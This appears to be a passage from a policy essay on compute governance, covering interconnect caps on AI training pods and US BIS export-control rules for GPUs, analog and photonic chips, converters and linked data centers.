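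The main weakness of interconnect as a test is that traffic depends on the training method, and methods can change faster than hardware. Low-communication training has already cut the data exchanged between copies of the model by a factor of hundreds. In simulations for *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, ordinary data parallelism ran 10 to 20 times slower when the devices were in different places, while Decoupled DiLoCo lost almost no speed. Distance and ordinary long-distance links are therefore no longer much of a barrier.

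A deliberate cap, however, allows far less bandwidth than those links provide. The links in Google DeepMind's run across four US regions were thousands of times as fast as Scher and Thiergart's limit, and participants in the Covenant-72B run downloaded data at an average of 240 times the limit. Simulations in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* suggest that splitting a run among separate sites adds little to the computing required, except when there are many sites with restricted memory and little bandwidth. Small pods with slow outside links create those conditions. For pretraining, the limit therefore seems strict enough to remain effective even after considerable progress in low-bandwidth training, provided the pods stay small.

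Reinforcement learning is the more serious objection. If most of the computing goes into generating text, most of that work can happen inside pods that appear to be serving users. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a limit might then slow training very little. But a full set of updated weights for a large model is too large to send over the capped link, so a trusted server that checks every load would catch many such runs. It might not catch adapters, since the 84-megabyte update for Llama 3.1 8B mentioned earlier would cross a 125 KB/s link in 11 minutes. The problem already exists with GPUs, but how much capability a developer could add in this way is unknown, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin list it among the questions for future work.

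Petrie and colleagues raise a related worry about mixture-of-experts models, arguing that the experts barely communicate, so each could train in its own pod as if it were a separate model. That may be true of experts that developers train independently, but in models like DeepSeek-V3 the traffic between experts can rival that of tensor parallelism.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker could also cheat without tampering with every chip, because a few compromised devices could relay averaged gradients between pods. Inspectors could counter this if the cap is enforced by separate network equipment at the boundary, where they can examine a small number of connections without access to the model or its code. They would still have to find any hidden connections.

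All these caps would need revision as devices and training methods change. Scher and Thiergart consider it an advantage that operators can adjust a cap by replacing network equipment, without building new chips. For the same reason, a country that left the agreement could remove its caps quickly.

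## What export-control law says about chips and links

Pods with capped links are still a proposal, but the United States has already tried a rule based on link speed, which applied to exports of single chips, not clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists goods that need a license for export to certain destinations. Each entry has a code, such as 3A090 for advanced chips or 4A003 for digital computers.

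### A year of limits on link speed

In October 2022, BIS began to require a license for chips sent to China if they met two conditions. The first was that the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. The second was that the chip could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory.

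Nvidia's A100 only just met both thresholds, with 312 teraflops × 16 bits = 4,992 and an NVLink speed of 600 GB/s. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast but had 400 GB/s of NVLink. The H800 was an H100 with its NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Its PCIe connection added 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s.

BIS dropped the link test in October 2023. Chips now need a license if their arithmetic is fast enough, whatever their links can carry.

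| GPU | Speed × bits | NVLink, GB/s | License for China under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

In explaining the change, BIS said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Llama example suggests why. Over the H800's links, the tensor-parallel traffic of one step would take 1.2 seconds instead of 0.53. Even if none of it overlapped with arithmetic, the step would grow from 6.2 to 6.9 seconds, about a tenth. The rule also did not restrict the network between servers, which carries the gradients.

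The 2023 document is not quite consistent about the transfer rate. BIS told a commenter who wanted a clearer definition of it that the agency "retains this parameter". But the new entry lists only measures of arithmetic, and so does the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

Nvidia then designed the H20 with slow arithmetic and the H100's full link speed. Link speed became a criterion again in April 2025, when Nvidia reported that the government now required a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government imposed this requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, without rewriting entry 3A090. It began granting licenses for the H20 that August.

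### DeepSeek's adaptation

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report of December 2024, training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or just under two months. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on NVLink. It used 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each token went to eight experts, which could be on at most four servers. A GPU sent the token once to each of those servers over the slower network, and NVLink carried it to the right GPUs within each server. GPUs sent tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format.

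Even so, exchanging data between experts would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek therefore ran the forward pass of one piece of work alongside the backward pass of another, so that one could compute while the other communicated. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each GPU for communication.

Only some of DeepSeek's efforts to reduce communication were a response to the export rule. Its servers had 50 GB/s of network bandwidth per GPU, the same as Meta's, so a developer with H100s would also have had reason to limit network traffic. The decision to avoid tensor parallelism is easier to attribute to the H800's slower NVLink. Nobody trained the same model on H100s, so it isn't clear how much the H800's links hindered training.

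The episode is a poor guide to how a strict interconnect limit would work. An H800 can still receive 200 GB/s over NVLink, which is 1.6 million times the 125 KB/s cap that Scher and Thiergart propose for a whole pod. Engineers can rearrange training to work at 200 GB/s, but that doesn't mean they could do the same under the proposed cap.

### Does an analog chip have a "digital processing unit"?

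Entry 3A090.a now covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that reach certain performance levels. The eCFR puts defined terms in quotation marks but not "digital processing units", so the phrase presumably has its ordinary meaning.

Almost every analog processor has some digital circuits, and IBM's chip contains digital processing units. The more important question is whether the analog arrays count toward the chip's performance.

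The entry's grammar suggests that analog operations don't count toward the threshold. It describes circuits with digital units "having" a given performance, which most naturally means the performance of the digital units. On that reading, a chip could do nearly all its multiplication in analog arrays and still fall below the threshold.

The technical note suggests the opposite, because it adds up performance "over all processing units on the integrated circuit" and omits the word "digital". Another note lists in-memory processors among the chips that the entry covers, but this gives only limited support to that reading because some in-memory processors are digital.

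The 2022 version was much clearer about analog and photonic hardware. One of its four lines covered analog and multi-level computing units and multiplied their speed by 8, treating each analog operation as 8-bit. Its technical notes gave photonic units and analog memory as examples. In 2023, BIS replaced all four lines with the present wording.

The broad reading is probably closer to what BIS intended, although the narrow one is probably closer to what it wrote. BIS said that it wanted to simplify the calculation, and that the new paragraphs "expand the scope of control". Neither aim fits well with releasing analog chips. A lawyer for a chip company could still argue that BIS used to name analog units and chose to stop. An exporter who wants certainty can ask BIS to classify a particular chip.

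Optical integrated circuits count as integrated circuits under the notes to entry 3A001, so a photonic chip isn't exempt merely because it uses light. PACE attaches its photonic chip to an electronic one, which makes it much like IBM's chip for this purpose. But a larger version of the MIT chip might have no digital processing unit if it left all the digital work to a separate computer.

### Counting total processing performance

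The measure of speed in entry 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length**

The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high enough performance density. Lower combinations of TPP and performance density fall under 3A090.b. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from both if they are not designed or marketed for data centers.

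A GPU's total processing performance (TPP) is often the same whichever number format is used to calculate it. Blackwell does 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 10,000 trillion 4-bit ones, and its TPP is 40,000 either way.

An analog array multiplies a voltage by a conductance, and neither has a bit length. At 80 nanoseconds per pass, Gokmen and Vlasov's proposed array would do about 210 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Its TPP depends on what an official puts in for the missing number:

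| Bit length | Possible reason | TPP of one array |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Effective bits of a noisy signal | 1,680 |
| 8 | Digital inputs like those of IBM's chip | 3,360 |
| 16 | Input converters like those Wu and colleagues assumed | 6,710 |

The definition refers to the inputs and doesn't mention noise, so it gives little support for counting effective bits. The number of bits entering the converters seems the most natural substitute. The choice matters only for chips near the threshold. Three of these arrays on one chip would exceed 4,800 even at 4 bits, if analog units count at all.

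Performance density is TPP divided by chip area. BIS added it so that buyers couldn't get around the rule with many smaller chips. But the area includes only logic chips made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. An analog array or photonic chip built with older, flat transistors would therefore have an area of zero, and the technical note doesn't explain how to divide by zero. The sensible interpretation may be that only the 4,800 threshold applies to such a chip, though a strict regulator could treat its density as infinite.

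Existing devices are too slow for this to matter yet. By their makers' peak figures, IBM's chip has a TPP of about 500 and Lightmatter's photonic processor about 1,050, even if all the analog operations count.

A module of Microsoft's planned optical computer, with 4 million weights and a pass every half nanosecond, would have a TPP of about 128,000 at 8 bits, more than three times that of a Blackwell GPU. Yet it might not fall under 3A090, because no integrated circuit would perform the multiplication if the module works like the existing machine. In that machine, the multiplication happens as light passes from one component through a grid of pixels to another.

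### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Later amendments have mostly changed who needs a license and how strictly BIS reviews applications. Before January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licenses to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under a new rule (BIS, 2026), it decides case by case, subject to certain conditions, if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

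The bandwidth in that rule is the speed at which a chip reads its memory, not the speed of its links to other chips. Memory bandwidth is a reasonable test for GPUs, but an analog memory array doesn't have to fetch its weights, so it could need very little DRAM bandwidth and pass the test at almost any computing speed. Only the TPP limit would then restrict it, so how analog operations are counted matters more.

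A rule from BIS (2025) also requires factories to judge chips they didn't design. They must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers unless they can show otherwise. One way is to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that an approved company packages the chip or the factory packages it outside China and certain other countries. In April, BIS (2026) extended a deadline in this scheme to the end of the year.

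Transistor count is a fair proxy for computing power in digital chips, but a much weaker one in photonic processors, which can do a great deal of arithmetic with few transistors. The presumption applies to logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors, so it might not cover a photonic chip from an older production line.

The most recent change is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It narrows the ways factories can overcome the presumption, adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a license, and restricts remote use of chips in foreign data centers. The rule's summary includes no change to the TPP thresholds.

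### Optical and neural computers

Entry 4A004 dates from an earlier idea of what advanced computers might look like. According to the eCFR, it still covers optical and neural computers and sets no speed threshold for either. A small experimental machine of either kind could therefore need a license to export to China when a much faster GPU does not.

Export-control law defines an optical computer as one that uses light to represent data and whose "computational logic elements" are "based on directly coupled ...". The law does not define "directly coupled", but the phrase suggests that light passes straight from one optical element into the next.

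PACE and Lightmatter's processor fit this description poorly because they convert their signals to digital after every multiplication. The MIT chip fits better, since its main signal stays optical from layer to layer, although electric current drives the nonlinear function. Microsoft's computer alternates between light and analog electronics. It could fall under neither entry, because none of its optical elements are directly coupled and no integrated circuit does the multiplication.

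Under export-control law, a neural computer must imitate neurons and have the "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on previous data. An analog array that trains in place comes close to meeting this definition, because its own circuits adjust its weights in response to data. Its wiring is fixed, but setting a conductance to zero has much the same effect as removing a connection. IBM's chip fits the definition less well because it receives finished weights from outside. A GPU changes weights only under software control.

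If these readings are right, an analog device could be export-controlled because it can train, while an inference chip with the same arrays is not. For single chips, entry 3A001 has long listed neural network integrated circuits, also without a speed threshold, and there are the same doubts about what the term includes.

### Converters

Since most analog and photonic processors depend on converters, these might seem a good place for a rule. Entry 4A003 now refers readers who are looking for conversion equipment to 3A002.h. That line covers equipment that turns analog signals into digital data and then outputs, stores or processes them, if it is fast enough for its resolution:

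| Resolution | Controlled above |
|---|---|
| 8 or 9 bits | 1.3 billion samples per second |
| 10 to 13 bits | 1.0 billion |
| 14 or 15 bits | 400 million |
| 16 bits or more | 180 million |

Entry 3A001 also controls converter chips by resolution and speed.

Two technical notes in the eCFR matter for AI hardware. They define a converter's resolution as the number of bits in its digital output and expressly exclude the effective number of bits, so a noisy 8-bit converter counts as 8 bits even if it can distinguish only a few levels. The sample rate of a device with many separate channels is that of its fastest single channel, not the total.

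The second note would exempt most analog memory arrays because the limit applies to each converter separately. If each of the 4,096 columns in Gokmen and Vlasov's array had its own converter, the array would produce 51 billion samples per second, but each converter would produce only 12.5 million, about a hundredth of the limit for 8 bits. Interleaved converters, which take turns sampling one signal, do count together, but an array doesn't need them.

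A fast photonic core is more likely to exceed the control threshold. If it produced a new 8-bit result on each output every half nanosecond, its converters would have to take 2 billion samples per second. A core with 7-bit converters would be exempt at any speed.

The entry gives waveform digitizers and data acquisition cards as examples. Lower limits might cover more AI hardware, but they would also cover much laboratory equipment. They would not cover systems that send analog signals between devices without converting them.

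### Links and clusters

Entry 4A003 deals with whole digital computers. The regulations define these as machines that accept, store, process and output data in discrete form and follow a changeable program. A server with Lightmatter's cards would meet this definition because of its Intel processors, whatever the cards do.

As BIS explained in 2023, entry 3A090 measures the performance of a single chip, while 4A003 measures performance across several chips. But 4A003 counts only calculations with numbers of at least 64 bits, so the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic used in AI training adds nothing to the total, and neither would an analog core.

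One line of 4A003 covers equipment designed to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 GB/s per link in one direction. Meta's network for Llama 3.1 ran at 50 GB/s per GPU, 25 times that limit. But the line excludes backplanes, passive equipment and "network access controllers". The limit also applies to each link separately, so many slower links in parallel would not exceed it.

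Ordinary network equipment probably falls outside it too. In 2023, a commenter asked about router and switch parts that are as fast as a controlled chip. BIS replied that the 2022 controls "were not intended to apply to telecommunications equipment", and that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer. At least under these entries, a cluster's processors may therefore need a license even if the switches that connect them do not.

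According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires suppliers to get a license if they know that a data center will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwell GPUs.

The count can include several sites. Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centers" as sites that pool resources, spread work among themselves and copy data so that they function as one, "including through digital links". The description sets no minimum link speed, which is an advantage over the 2022 test because developers who use DiLoCo can train across several sites with very little bandwidth. It is less certain whether sites that synchronize only every few hundred steps function as one.

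The word "including" suggests that digital links are only an example, so two sites joined by analog optical signals could still count as linked. But the rule covers only chips under 3A090, computers that contain them, and related items. Analog or photonic processors that don't fall under 3A090 don't count toward the 12 million, no matter how many a data center has or how they are connected.
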